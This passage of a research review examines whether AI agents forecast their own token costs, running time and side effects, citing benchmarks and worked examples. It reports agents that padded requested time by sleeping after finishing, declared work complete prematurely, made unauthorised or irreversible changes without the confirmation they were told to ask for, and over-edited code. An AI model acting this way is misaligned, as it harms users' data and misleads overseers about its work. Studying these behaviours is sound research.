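Also, only the Sokoban prompt presented the run as the model's own, by asking whether "you" could finish. The SWE-bench prompt referred to "the agent", and the warehouse prompt told the model that it was evaluating historical runs. Models might judge their own work differently if told it was theirs. The runs were also already over, so a forecast couldn't influence what happened next. A live agent that predicted it would run out of tokens could look for an approach that uses fewer tokens or ask for a larger budget.

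### Stopping runs that look hopeless

A late warning can still save money. Lin and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the harness had stopped each run the first time the agent answered "impossible". This would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, and reduced the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The savings varied widely by environment:

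| Model | Search-R1 | Sokoban | SWE-bench | Warehouse | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0% | 31% | 20% | 91% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 48% | 51% | 71% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 28% | 45% | 74% | 50% |
| Qwen3-235B | 19% | 13% | 7% | 85% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4% | 11% | 29% | 42% | 28% |

The overall figures depend heavily on the warehouse, where the researchers decided that half of the runs would fail and by how much. Some cash targets were almost twice what the run earned. The SWE-bench column is a better guide to practical savings and is still encouraging. Four of the five models would have saved between a fifth and a half of the tokens in failed runs, with no false alarms among the sampled turns.

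False alarms were a much bigger problem in the warehouse than the overall loss of success suggests. GPT-5.2 wrongly answered "impossible" 176 times in runs that met their targets. With ten forecasts per run, those answers must have come from at least 18 of the 64 successful runs. Stopping those runs would have reduced the success rate in the warehouse from 50% to 36% or less. Qwen3-235B gave 189 false alarms, which must have come from at least 19 successful runs. Across all four environments, even these minimums would lower each model's success rate by at least 4 points, so the reported range of 1.6 to 4.2 points looks too low.

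The savings also don't count the tokens used in asking agents for forecasts. The agents could write up to 800 tokens per answer, and the entire budget in Sokoban was only 2,500. On long coding tasks, a forecast would use a relatively small share of the total tokens, though asking at every turn would still add up.

A larger study suggests that early warnings may mostly identify hard tasks rather than bad attempts. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 147,002 recorded coding runs, many of them repeated attempts at the same task. They trained separate programs to predict failure from the first part of a run, rather than asking the agents for forecasts. After 20,000 tokens, when most agents in the main dataset had already run a test, these programs did no better than chance at telling successful from failed attempts at the same task (AUROC 0.50). They did better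 when comparing runs on different tasks, because some tasks are harder than others.

If a warning only means that the task is hard, restarting won't help. Under a cap of 75,000 tokens, an agent that restarts after 20,000 has only 55,000 left and has to read the same files again. Srinivasan and colleagues compared restarting with continuing in 224 combinations of token cap and stopping rule. In 216 of them, continuing solved more tasks and used fewer tokens on average. Giving up without a retry saves tokens, but a filter that rejected the hardest tasks before the run would save more.

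These results don't refute the savings in BAGEN, which come from agents giving up. An agent might also have information about its own run that a separate program can't detect. But Lin and colleagues pooled runs on different tasks, so they didn't test whether an agent's warnings distinguish bad attempts from good ones at the same task.

Warnings of failure also can't save the tokens that an agent spends after it has solved the task. *Termination Lag* (2026) measures when a coding agent's fix first becomes correct. The tokens spent after that point are the most that stopping after a success could save.

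### Showing agents their budget live

Later experiments gave agents a running total of their usage, so they no longer had to keep count. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) told agents their total and remaining budget at every turn of tasks involving everyday apps. Even with this information, Qwen3.5-9B stayed within its token budget in fewer than half of its runs before any special training. With a budget of 36 turns, it completed only 37% of tasks within the limit.

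A running total can have the opposite effect on agents that would otherwise stop too soon. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a display of used and remaining tool calls for agents that search the web. Without the display, Gemini 2.5 Pro made only about 14 of the 100 searches it was allowed per question, and answered 12.6% of questions correctly on a hard benchmark. With the display and a limit of ten calls per tool, it answered 12.8% correctly at 31% lower cost.

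That saving comes from comparing two different limits. When both agents had a limit of ten, the one with the display answered 12.8% of questions correctly, compared with 10.3% for the other, but cost 31% more per question (6.8 cents instead of 5.2). The display seems to have encouraged the agent to use more of what it was allowed, probably because it also included an instruction to make the best use of the available resources.

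In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested whether the information about the budget helped or just the extra text. They had a small open-weight coding model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, repair short Python programs, with 544 runs in each condition. In the runs with a token limit, which allowed about two attempts, the prompt either mentioned the limit, contained an unrelated sentence of similar length as a placebo, or had no added sentence.

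| Condition | Programs repaired | Tokens per repaired program |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 73.5% | 13,720 |
| Limit, no added sentence | 53.5% | 1,179 |
| Limit, unrelated sentence | 60.7% | 992 |
| Limit, agent told about it | 57.9% | 1,053 |

Telling the agent about the limit did not clearly help more than adding the unrelated sentence, which said only that the task was part of a batch of automated evaluations. Compared with no added sentence, the message about the limit helped by 4.4 points and the unrelated one by 7.2, a difference of −2.8 points (95% confidence interval from −6.2 to +0.7). A countdown of remaining tokens at every turn also did no better than a neutral message (58.0% compared with 58.7%). Liu and colleagues did not compare their display with an unrelated message, so some of its benefit may have come from the added text.

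The limit itself cut the cost of each repaired program by more than 90%, but also prevented a fifth of all runs from succeeding. However, Nabi and colleagues used very tight limits, and an agent with two attempts has little to plan. Frontier models on long tasks would have more room to use the information, but nobody has repeated the placebo test with them.

On long tasks, some agents have made the opposite mistake and used too little of their budget. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two agents that could check their token, computing and time budgets at any time. Both finished with more than half of their API budget unspent. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected the paper again. The study attributes this to the agents' poor sense of how much they can do in a few hours, because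 the models learned from text about people, who work at a very different speed.

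## Do agents underestimate how long they will take?

Agents usually don't underestimate how long they will take. The leading agents usually forecast more time than they need, the opposite of the planning fallacy in people. Forecasts are too short for some small models and for runs that get stuck.

### Seconds forecast as minutes

Garikaparthi timed four models on 68 tasks that each called for a single answer, from writing "hello world" to implementing a regular-expression engine. Most answers took between 1 and 90 seconds. The median forecast was 6.1 times the actual time for GPT-5 and 3.6 times for GPT-4o, but only 0.55 times for OLMo3-7B and 0.78 times for Qwen3-8B, two small open models. But the small models' forecasts did not reliably correlate with the actual times, and a few were so long that the mean ratio of forecast to actual time was above 1 for both models.

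GPT-5's median ratio of forecast to actual time fell from 8.9 at low reasoning effort to 3.8 at high effort. Garikaparthi attributes this apparent improvement to slower answers rather than better judgement, because the forecasts were too long and extra reasoning brought the actual time closer to them. Qwen3-8B's forecasts were already too short, and switching on reasoning lowered its median ratio from 0.78 to 0.59. Garikaparthi concludes that the model doesn't account for its own reasoning. But reasoning made its output three to five times longer, so unchanged forecasts would have lowered the ratio to roughly 0.16 to 0.26. The model seems to have allowed for some, but not all, of the extra time.

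Garikaparthi also asked the models which of two tasks would take them longer. They ordered almost all random pairs correctly, so he put together 26 harder pairs. In 11 of these, the task that looked harder was supposed to finish sooner. For example, FizzBuzz, a standard programming exercise, took 4.7 seconds, while explaining how to swap two variables took 20.3 seconds. GPT-5 got only 2 of the 11 right, and random guessing would do that badly only about 3% of the time. The other three models got about half right.

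GPT-5 therefore seems to judge time by apparent difficulty. Garikaparthi deliberately chose pairs on which a rule that usually works well would fail, so GPT-5 may still rank ordinary tasks well. There were also only 11 pairs, and in four of them the two times differed by less than a tenth.

His last experiment used six tasks with tools, such as building a landing page and refactoring old code. GPT-5 completed all six, each in 41 to 75 seconds, but its forecasts were 6 to 26 times the actual time. GPT-4o completed only two. Four of its runs lasted between 609 and 616 seconds, and its forecast was too short in three of them. These similar times suggest that a ten-minute limit ended the runs, in which case finishing the work would have taken even longer. As with other costs, overconfidence about success can by itself make a time forecast too low.

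### Forecasts for longer work

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested three newer agents on 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks, ranging from multiple-choice science questions to training a small language model. They removed the benchmarks' time limits, so each agent decided when it had finished.

| Agent | Forecasts too long | Median forecast | Median actual time | Average forecast ratio | Typical miss | Slope |
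|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 15 min | 6 min | about 3 | 3.8 times | 0.89 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 15 min | 10 min | 1.4 | 2.9 times | 1.12 |
| Fable 5.1 | 63% | 15 min | 13 min | 1.3 | 2.6 times | 0.89 |

All three agents had the same median forecast, so Sol's larger overestimate comes mainly from its shorter runs.

The typical miss counts both overestimates and underestimates. Fable's forecasts were only 1.3 times too long on average, but a typical forecast was off by a factor of 2.6. Most of its error is therefore scatter, which would remain even if every forecast were divided by 1.3. Bias accounts for more of Sol's error. If Sol's errors roughly follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, dividing its forecasts by three would reduce its typical miss from a factor of 3.8 to about 2.6, the same as Fable's.

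The slope of the log-log regression described earlier measures how closely forecasts track task length, apart from any constant bias. With a slope of 0.89, a task that takes ten times as long gets a forecast $10^{0.89} \approx 7.8$ times as long. With Astra's slope of 1.12, the forecast is about 13 times as long. Both are fairly close to ten, so the agents did distinguish short tasks from long ones, but their forecasts were too long across most of the range.

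An earlier experiment by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko shows why the average ratio isn't enough. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 rebuilt existing programs from scratch and gave a time forecast in the first line of their output. Both tended to guess about an hour and a half whatever the program. That happened to be close to Opus's usual running time, so its average forecast was close too, at 99 minutes against an actual 85. GPT-5.5 forecast 72 minutes on average and took 17.5. The slopes were only 0.24 for Opus and 0.19 for GPT-5.5, so if one program took Opus ten times as long as another, its forecast was only about 1.7 times as long.

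The slopes in the larger test may be higher because the tasks were more varied, not because the newer agents judge their own speed better. It's easy to predict that training a model will take longer than answering a science question, but harder to predict which of two programs will take longer to rebuild. Chance variation between runs also flattens the slope more when the actual times cover a narrower range.

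Letting an agent see more of the task did not consistently improve its time forecasts. In another experiment on rebuilding programs, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko gave Opus 5 and Sol the task description alone, the description and documentation, or both plus a sandbox for trying things out. Sol's forecasts got longer with each addition, even though it usually stopped after about half an hour.

### Asking about a human instead

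One possible explanation is that agents repeat how long the work would take a person. To test this, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Fable 5 and Sol how long a task would take "you", "a frontier AI agent" or "a skilled human professional". Fable's estimates for the professional were about four times as long as those for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long. By comparison, a small wording change, replacing "complete" with "finish", changed the estimates by only about 10%.

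The models therefore don't just give human times as their own forecasts. They expected to be about ten times faster than a person on long tasks, no faster on short tasks, and slower at operating a desktop computer. For rebuilding LuaJIT, a fast implementation of the Lua programming language, Fable forecast 480 minutes for itself and 240,000 minutes for a human, which is about two years of full-time work.

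This experiment doesn't show whether the models' estimates of how long people take were right. The models might estimate human times accurately and underestimate how much faster they are, or they might overestimate both human times and their own.

### What a model can know about its own speed

A model can learn from its training data how long tasks take people, and a prompt can include the current time. But as Garikaparthi points out, the model can't observe its own generation speed or the time that passes while it writes. In his example, 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip, 20 on a consumer one and 8 through an online service.

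Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, write the relationship as

$$\text{time} = \text{tokens} \times \text{seconds per token}.$$

They tested whether models understand the first factor by showing six open models 300 pairs of chatbot responses and asking which had taken longer to generate. They told the models that the same model had written both responses at a constant speed. The models chose correctly 67% to 92% of the time, and 93% to 100% when they also saw the token counts. The models evidently account for the fact that longer text takes longer to write, which is enough to compare two responses but not to predict how many minutes either will take.

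The second factor can change while the model stays the same. OpenAI's *Fast mode* states that GPT-5.6 Sol is available at up to 2.5 times the standard speed. Anthropic's *Fast mode* describes a similar increase for Claude Opus 5.5 and specifies that the model is the same. An agent that doesn't know which speed the customer has paid for can't reliably convert tokens into minutes, even if it predicts the number of tokens perfectly.

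Agents also have to wait for their tools. In the scientific tasks that Wiedmann and colleagues ran, tools took 54% to 73% of the running time, depending on the model. If tools take 6 minutes of a 10-minute run, generating text 2.5 times faster only shortens the run to 7.6 minutes. An agent therefore also has to estimate how long its tests will take and how quickly a website will respond.

The log of a finished run usually contains enough clues to work out how long the run took. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked the three agents about their finished runs on 23 tasks. With the normal log, Sol was typically off by a factor of only 1.07. After the researchers removed timestamps, tool durations and other explicit clues, Sol was off by a factor of 5.4, and Astra and Fable by about 2.6. The stripped logs also lacked the models' hidden reasoning, and this probably explains much of Sol's error,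 because reasoning can make up nearly all of a run on a science question. Without those questions, Sol was off by a factor of only 1.7. Still, the agents seem to infer elapsed time mainly from written clues. In Garikaparthi's experiments, which gave the models no such clues, GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for answers that took 8 seconds, and 30 seconds for runs that took ten minutes.

### Too few tokens, too many minutes

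It may seem odd that agents forecast too few tokens but too much time, since more tokens normally take longer. The two errors are compatible if the agent also underestimates its speed. Suppose a run uses a million tokens in 10 minutes, but the agent forecasts 500,000 tokens and 30 minutes. The actual speed is 100,000 tokens per minute, while the forecasts imply about 16,700. In general,

$$\frac{\text{implied speed}}{\text{actual speed}} = \frac{\text{forecast ratio for tokens}}{\text{forecast ratio for time}} = \frac{0.5}{3} = \frac{1}{6}.$$

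The agent's forecasts imply that it works six times more slowly than it does, so it can expect to do half as much work as it will and still forecast three times as many minutes as it needs. A long time forecast is therefore not evidence that an agent expects too much work.

Speed here means total tokens divided by total time, including time spent waiting for tools. The agent might therefore know how fast it writes but expect its tools to be very slow. If the 10-minute run consists of 4 minutes of writing and 6 of waiting, an agent that knows its writing speed but expects to write half as much as it does would allow 2 minutes for writing. The other 28 minutes of its 30-minute forecast would be for tools, almost five times the actual wait.

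The factor of three is Sol's average, but the factor of one half is invented, because Bai and colleagues don't report an average ratio for tokens. With Fable 5.1's time ratio of 1.3 and the same token ratio, the implied speed would be 2.6 times too slow.

No agent is known to have made both errors on the same task. Bai and colleagues tested older models on software repairs and let them explore the code before forecasting tokens. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested newer models on a much wider mix of tasks and had them forecast minutes from the task description alone. The newer models might forecast tokens better, or the older ones might forecast time differently. Asking one agent to forecast both tokens and minutes before the same run would settle this, and the log of a normal run already records the actual figures for both.

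### Working for a requested time

Agents can be much better at working for a requested time than at predicting how long they will take. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told the same three agents to work on each task "for a full" number of minutes or hours. They tested three durations per task, and the longest was typically 16 times the shortest. The agents could check a clock, and nothing forced them to stop at the requested time.

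| Agent | Runs within 5% of the request | Typical miss | Increase in running time when asked for 16 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 4% | 2.9 times | 1.9 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 1.8 times | 5.0 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 1.2 times | 12.1 times |

Fable was typically the most accurate agent at forecasting how long it would take, but the least accurate at working for a requested length of time. Astra was typically off by a factor of 2.9 when forecasting its time, but by only 1.2 when given a time to work for. An agent can meet a requested time without knowing how long the task needs, as long as it keeps checking the clock and can fill the time.

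Astra sometimes filled the requested time by doing nothing. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read the logs of 49 runs with tools that Astra had ended on time. In 11, it was still improving its result or waiting for a job it needed near the end. In 24, it re-checked earlier work, which can be useful. In the other 14, it appeared to have finished and then ran a command to sleep until the time was up. Sol slept in 3 of its 13 on-time runs with tools. Fable was still working near the end of all four of its on-time runs with tools, although on one science question it had an answer after about 20 seconds and kept checking the clock until the requested 75 seconds had passed.

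On nearly two thirds of the tasks, an agent scored the same when asked to work for the longest time as when asked to work for the shortest, and it scored higher on only about a quarter. But stopping early can lower the score a lot on some tasks. On one desktop task, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour.

Fable also ran over on some short requests because it started counting late. Asked to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question, it thought for ten minutes before first checking the clock, counted from there and answered after 15 minutes. That run used Codex, OpenAI's harness for coding agents, instead of Fable's usual Claude Code. Swapping harnesses made little difference overall, and Astra followed time requests far more closely than Fable in both.

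Agents can respond differently to a time limit than to a request to work for a set time. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 26 long engineering tasks with full time limits of 4 to 18 hours, and varied the limit from 1/128 of the full time to all of it. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol used almost all of every limit. Claude Fable 5.2 stopped after 82% to 88% of the time allowed, and Claude Opus 5.5 after 60% to 75%. Fable 5.1's running time hardly responded to requests overall, but it responded fairly strongly on open-ended tasks, where there was always something left to improve. All of the engineering tasks were of that kind, which may explain why the two results differ.

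A stated limit can also change how much work an agent does, even if the agent never reaches it. Opus 5.5 scored 14 points higher when Cole and colleagues told it that it had eight hours instead of four to design an aircraft, although 38 of the 48 runs with the eight-hour limit finished within four hours. Asking an agent for a forecast might have a similar effect if the agent then paces itself to match the forecast. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko avoided this problem in their main forecasting test by using separate sessions for the forecast and the work.

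Agents need to know how much time is left to use it well. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) reports that agents negotiating with each other almost always reached a deal when the limit was a number of turns. With a limit in real time, they often did much better if the prompt kept telling them how much time remained.

Many agents don't check the clock even when they have one. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 665 runs by seven somewhat older models on research-engineering tasks with limits of 2 to 12 hours. Agents checked the clock in only 10% of the runs. In 66% of the runs, the agent chose to stop, at a median of 32% of the time allowed. When agents chose to stop, they claimed the work was complete in 87% of their final messages and mentioned time in only 3%. Other runs of the same model on the same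 task that had a similar score at that point and continued gained an average of 4.8 more points out of 100. The agents that stopped seem to have done so because they thought they had finished, not because they expected the remaining work to take too long.

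## Do agents foresee the side effects of their actions?

No published study appears to have asked an agent before a run what unrequested changes it would make, then checked the answer, so the idea that agents underestimate side effects is a conjecture. Researchers have tested whether agents can predict the result of their next action, and they have counted the unrequested changes that agents make.

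A side effect can cost far more than the run that caused it, yet it never appears on the token bill. A fix may break a test elsewhere in the repository, and someone then has to find out why. An agent may delete a record that somebody needs, or email the wrong customer and have no way to recall the message. Subtracting such costs from the earlier formula for the net value of an attempt gives

$$pB - C - S,$$

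where $S$ is the mean cost of side effects per run. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of earning \$20 and each run costs \$2, for an average gain of \$16. If one run in a thousand also destroys data that cost \$20,000 to restore, $S$ is \$20 and the agent loses an average of \$4 per run. It could forecast its success and its token bill perfectly and still miss this.

An agent can predict the result of a single action more easily than the side effects of a whole run, because those also depend on actions it hasn't chosen yet. For example, an agent about to run a script that deletes old customer records may correctly predict that the script will finish without an error, and may recognise that nobody can restore the records afterwards. It could still fail to foresee that, ten turns later, it will edit a shared settings file to fix a problem the script caused.

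### Predicting the next action

Agents can learn to predict what their next action will do. In *ANTE*, Ge, Ruan and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents to write a short statement before every action. The agent summarizes the situation in one sentence and predicts whether the command will exit cleanly and whether the check it runs, such as a test, will pass. It also decides whether to trust this forecast or abstain. It takes the action either way, so abstaining only means that it doesn't vouch for the forecast.

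In the first of two training stages, Ge and colleagues fine-tuned models on 12,500 successful software repair runs, with a forecast added to each step. They took the forecasts from logs that already contained the outcomes, so the models learned to write forecasts from examples that relied on hindsight.

The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns rewards. The model earned a reward for solving the task, and a separate training signal pushed each forecast towards the actual outcome. When an action ran a check with a clear result, the model also gained $\alpha$ for trusting a correct forecast, lost $\gamma$ for trusting a wrong one and lost a smaller amount $\kappa$ for abstaining. If a forecast has a probability $p$ of being right, trusting it earns an average of

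$$p\alpha - (1-p)\gamma, \qquad \text{with } \gamma = \frac{\alpha q^*}{1-q^*}.$$

This is positive only if $p$ is above the target accuracy $q^*$. With a target of 0.8 and $\alpha = 1$, the penalty for a wrong trusted forecast is 4. Abstaining is also penalized, so the model should trust some forecasts with $p$ below the target. If the penalty for abstaining is 0.5, trusting is better whenever $p$ is above 0.7.

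The method also uses these rewards to assign credit to individual steps. For each step, it adds up the trust-or-abstain rewards from that step to the end of the run. It then compares the total with those of other steps where the agent made the same forecast, across several attempts at the same task. Steps with above-average totals get extra credit.

During reinforcement learning, the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters, improved from 44% to 69% correct forecasts. This share partly depends on how often checks pass. If 69% of checks passed, an agent that always forecast a pass would also be right 69% of the time. The trained model solved 57.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.0% for a model trained the same way but without forecasts. A version with forecasts but without the trust rewards and step credit solved 54.2%, so adding forecasts accounted for about half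 of the gain, and adding the trust rewards and step credit accounted for the rest.

When the agent abstains or expects a check to fail, it can also propose three alternatives and run the one with the best forecast. This raised the largest model's success rate only slightly, to 57.8%.

Ge and colleagues illustrate the purpose of the method with an example of a side effect. An agent has to fix one failing date test in a repository with 242 tests. Changing the output of the parse() function would fix that test but break other code that uses the function. An agent that foresees this can add a default value instead, and all 242 tests pass.

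But the training only partly rewards this kind of foresight. If the agent runs just the date test, "pass" is a correct forecast even if the edit broke something else. When an action runs no check, the forecast covers only whether the command exits without an error, and a command that deletes the wrong file may well exit without one. The higher accuracy therefore doesn't show that the agents got better at foreseeing side effects.

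Other work on predicting actions is similarly narrow. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), training raised a model's accuracy in predicting the terminal's next response from 69.9% to 78.3%, counting only turns in which the model wrote an explicit prediction. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) describes agents that predict what a proposed change will accomplish and list ways it could go wrong, but deliberately limits the prediction to that one action. Small errors add up over a run. If an agent predicted each action correctly 95% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get every prediction right in only about a fifth of 30-turn runs.

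### Trying an action in a simulator

An agent that can't predict an action's consequences could test the action in a simulator first. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave this option to nine models that can read images. The tasks included navigation, moving objects with a robot arm, and Sokoban, where some wrong pushes can't be undone. The simulator was a copy of the task environment, so it accurately showed what an action would do.

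The models used the simulator in anywhere from 7% of tasks (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) to nearly 100% (Llama 4 Maverick). GPT-5 used it in 21%. Access to the simulator raised the average success rate by one or two percentage points for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, made no difference for one model, and lowered it by four to eight points for the other six. With the simulator, GPT-5 solved 14% of Sokoban puzzles instead of 6%. Average results were even worse when the agents were required to simulate their actions before taking them.

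The simulator was accurate, so bad predictions can't explain these results. Qian and colleagues found that agents often got stuck in loops or kept replanning without making progress. But the models are now old, and the researchers measured whether agents reached their goals, not whether they avoided side effects.

### Recognising what nobody can undo

In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) tested whether small models take care with irreversible actions. They built a simulated office with 18 tools, each with one of four labels. A "pure" tool only calculates something from its inputs, a "read" tool looks something up, a "write" tool makes a change that can be corrected later, and a "destructive" tool takes an irreversible action. Sending an email is destructive because the recipient may already have read it. The models didn't see the labels but were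 instructed to ask for confirmation before any irreversible action.

Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, made 94 destructive tool calls without confirmation in 498 tasks. It asked for confirmation before about two thirds of deletions but rarely before sending an email. It also changed unrelated items in 10% of tasks. Fine-tuning on correct runs almost eliminated these mistakes in office tasks, but not in an online shop whose tools were absent from the training data. There, the original model made 7 purchases, cancellations or refunds without confirmation in 547 tasks, while the main fine-tuned version made 24. Kovalenko and Redchych think the model learned to be careful with particular tool names rather than with irreversible effects. Adding labels to the tool descriptions and varying the tool names during training only reduced the number to 19.

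These results show how the models behaved, but not what they expected. A model that sends an email without asking may still have predicted that it couldn't recall the message. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) reports that agents were more willing to act when the action could be undone, which is some evidence that they take reversibility into account.

Tool descriptions may not tell an agent how easily its actions can be undone. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 tools into five draft classes by how easily someone could reverse their effects. The tools' own annotations disagreed with this classification for 118 of the 481 tools where a comparison was possible, though the draft may also contain errors.

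Some commands also have effects that aren't obvious from the command itself. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes 11 tasks in which a routine command, such as one that cleans up build files, also causes damage. No agent reliably prevented the damage on an ordinary file system. With a file system that could restore earlier versions, Claude noticed that a formatting script had deleted two documentation files and undid the change. It read the script and recognised it as destructive only after that. In cases like this, an agent could foresee the side effect only by reading the script before running it.

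### Counting unrequested changes

Larger models make unrequested changes too. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports on 11 models that each attempted 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, the agent made at least one unauthorised change. Among runs that achieved the user's goal, the rate was 4.1% when the request was clear. The rate for all successful runs was 12.8%, which is misleading because 192 of the 252 successful runs with unauthorised changes involved ambiguous requests. In those runs, the agent should have asked a question first, and the benchmark counted the goal as achieved whatever the agent did.

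An agent may foresee a change that the user didn't request. In one task, a user asked for a reply to a client's complaint, and four of the 11 models also added a comment to a related support ticket. They probably meant to add it, and might have mentioned it if asked for their plans.

The same problem arises with code. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) analysed 7,660 successful runs by 18 models, undoing each block of changes separately and rerunning the task's tests to see whether the block was necessary. On SWE-bench Verified, about 11% of the blocks in an average agent's fix could be undone without failing the tests, compared with about 14% for human developers. Of the agents' unneeded blocks, 89% changed how the program behaved.

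Goel and colleagues also asked the models to justify each change in their finished fixes and drop any they couldn't justify. The models caught only 35.5% of the code that a stricter check marked as unneeded. This suggests that agents have trouble recognising unnecessary changes even after making them, though they may have foreseen making those changes.

### How a direct test would work

To test this, researchers would ask an agent before a run to list every file, record and service it expected to change, including changes that the task didn't request. They would then compare the list with what actually changed. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) already records such changes by taking snapshots of simulated workplace services before and after each run, and it treats any change that the task doesn't explain as a side effect. Its simulation leaves out automatic notifications, so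 the test would also need a log of outgoing messages.

In this invented example, a user asks an agent to move a customer's appointment and send the customer a confirmation:

| Change | Requested | Listed before the run | Happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the appointment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Email the customer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Comment on a support ticket | No | Yes | Yes |
| Add a note to the customer's file | No | Yes | No |
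| Email two outside guests | No | No | Yes |
| Cancel the room booking | No | No | Yes |

If $L$ is the set of listed changes and $A$ the set of actual changes, the two scores are

$$\text{share foreseen} = \frac{|L \cap A|}{|A|}, \qquad \text{share that occurred} = \frac{|L \cap A|}{|L|}.$$

The agent foresaw three of the five actual changes (60%), and three of the four changes it listed occurred (75%). The second score is needed because an agent could get 100% on the first by listing every file and record it has access to. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (2026) uses the same two measures to test whether coding agents find the tests affected by a code change, but it scores the tests they edit rather than a list made in advance.

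Counting the requested changes makes the agent seem better at predicting its effects than it is, because it only had to read the task to list them. It foresaw one of the three unrequested changes that happened (33%). It listed two unrequested changes, so its forecast ratio for the number of side effects is 2/3, an underestimate. The ratio alone isn't enough to measure foresight, since an agent that listed three wrong side effects would have a ratio of 1 without foreseeing any.

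Counting changes also gives a harmless comment the same weight as a serious mistake. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) defines an action's expected harm as the probability that it is wrong times the size of the consequences. A test could similarly weight each side effect by the cost of fixing it. If the comment costs \$1 to fix, the guest emails \$50 and the room booking \$9, the agent, which foresaw only the comment, predicted a third of the side effects but less than 2% of their total cost.

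An experiment in *Task Success Is Not Enough* seems to be the closest anyone has come to this test. Three models had to list all their intended changes before making them. For Qwen 3.5 Plus, the share of runs with unauthorised changes fell from 24.3% to 13.0%. The declines for GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 were smaller and could be due to chance. The study doesn't report how well the lists matched the actual changes.

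As in the main test of running-time forecasts, researchers should collect the lists in separate sessions, so that writing a list can't affect the run. If they also repeated each run, they could ask the agent for the probability of each change and grade its answers with the Brier score. Agents might list too many side effects rather than too few, much as the leading agents overestimate their running time.

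## Are low cost forecasts a real bias, and what could cause them?

A forecast of token use can be too low most of the time without being biased, because token use is skewed across agent runs. Most runs use a moderate number of tokens, and a few use many times more. The most likely value, the median and the mean therefore differ, and an agent asked how many tokens it will use could honestly report any of them.

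### Three honest forecasts of the same cost

A common model for skewed costs is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the cost follows a bell curve. If that curve has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$\text{most likely value} = e^{\mu-\sigma^2}, \qquad \text{median} = e^{\mu}, \qquad \text{mean} = e^{\mu+\sigma^2/2}.$$

The table shows how honest forecasts perform for a run with a median token use of 1 million and $\sigma = 1$. The average in the last column is a geometric mean.

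| Quantity forecast | Forecast | Runs that cost more | Average forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely value | 370,000 | 84% | 0.37 |
| Median | 1,000,000 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Mean | 1,650,000 | 31% | 1.65 |

An agent that reported the most likely cost would look badly optimistic, even if it knew the distribution of costs perfectly. Its forecasts would also be a poor basis for a budget, because over many such tasks they would add up to only 22% of the actual cost.

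A $\sigma$ of 1 is realistic for an agent that knows only the kind of task. GPT-5.4's mean token use on coding tasks was 1.5 to 1.9 times its median, depending on the harness, and $\sigma = 1$ implies 1.65 times. If an agent knew everything about a task, its only uncertainty would be the chance variation between runs. The most expensive of four runs costs about twice as much as the cheapest, which implies a $\sigma$ of roughly 0.34. At that $\sigma$, 63% of runs would still cost more than the most likely value, though that value would be only 11% below the median. For agents that have looked at the code, $\sigma$ is between 0.34 and 1.

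*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) argues that a forecaster needs to know either which quantity to report or how the forecast will be scored. Forecasting the mean minimizes expected squared error, while forecasting the median minimizes expected absolute error. In the paper's simulation of a volatile asset price, a statistician who knows the true process forecasts the mean each day, while a pessimist always forecasts the same tiny value. Over 100,000 forecasts, the pessimist has a slightly lower absolute error (0.96 against 0.97). *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017) notes that, in general, no scoring function rewards an honest report of the most likely value, so asking for that value is unwise for most purposes.

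Bai and colleagues asked agents to predict how many tokens "will be consumed" without specifying whether to give the mean, the median or the most likely value. Accurate forecasts of the most likely value would have been too low on most tasks, as the agents' forecasts were. The direction of the error is therefore weak evidence of bias, and without an average forecast ratio there is little other evidence.

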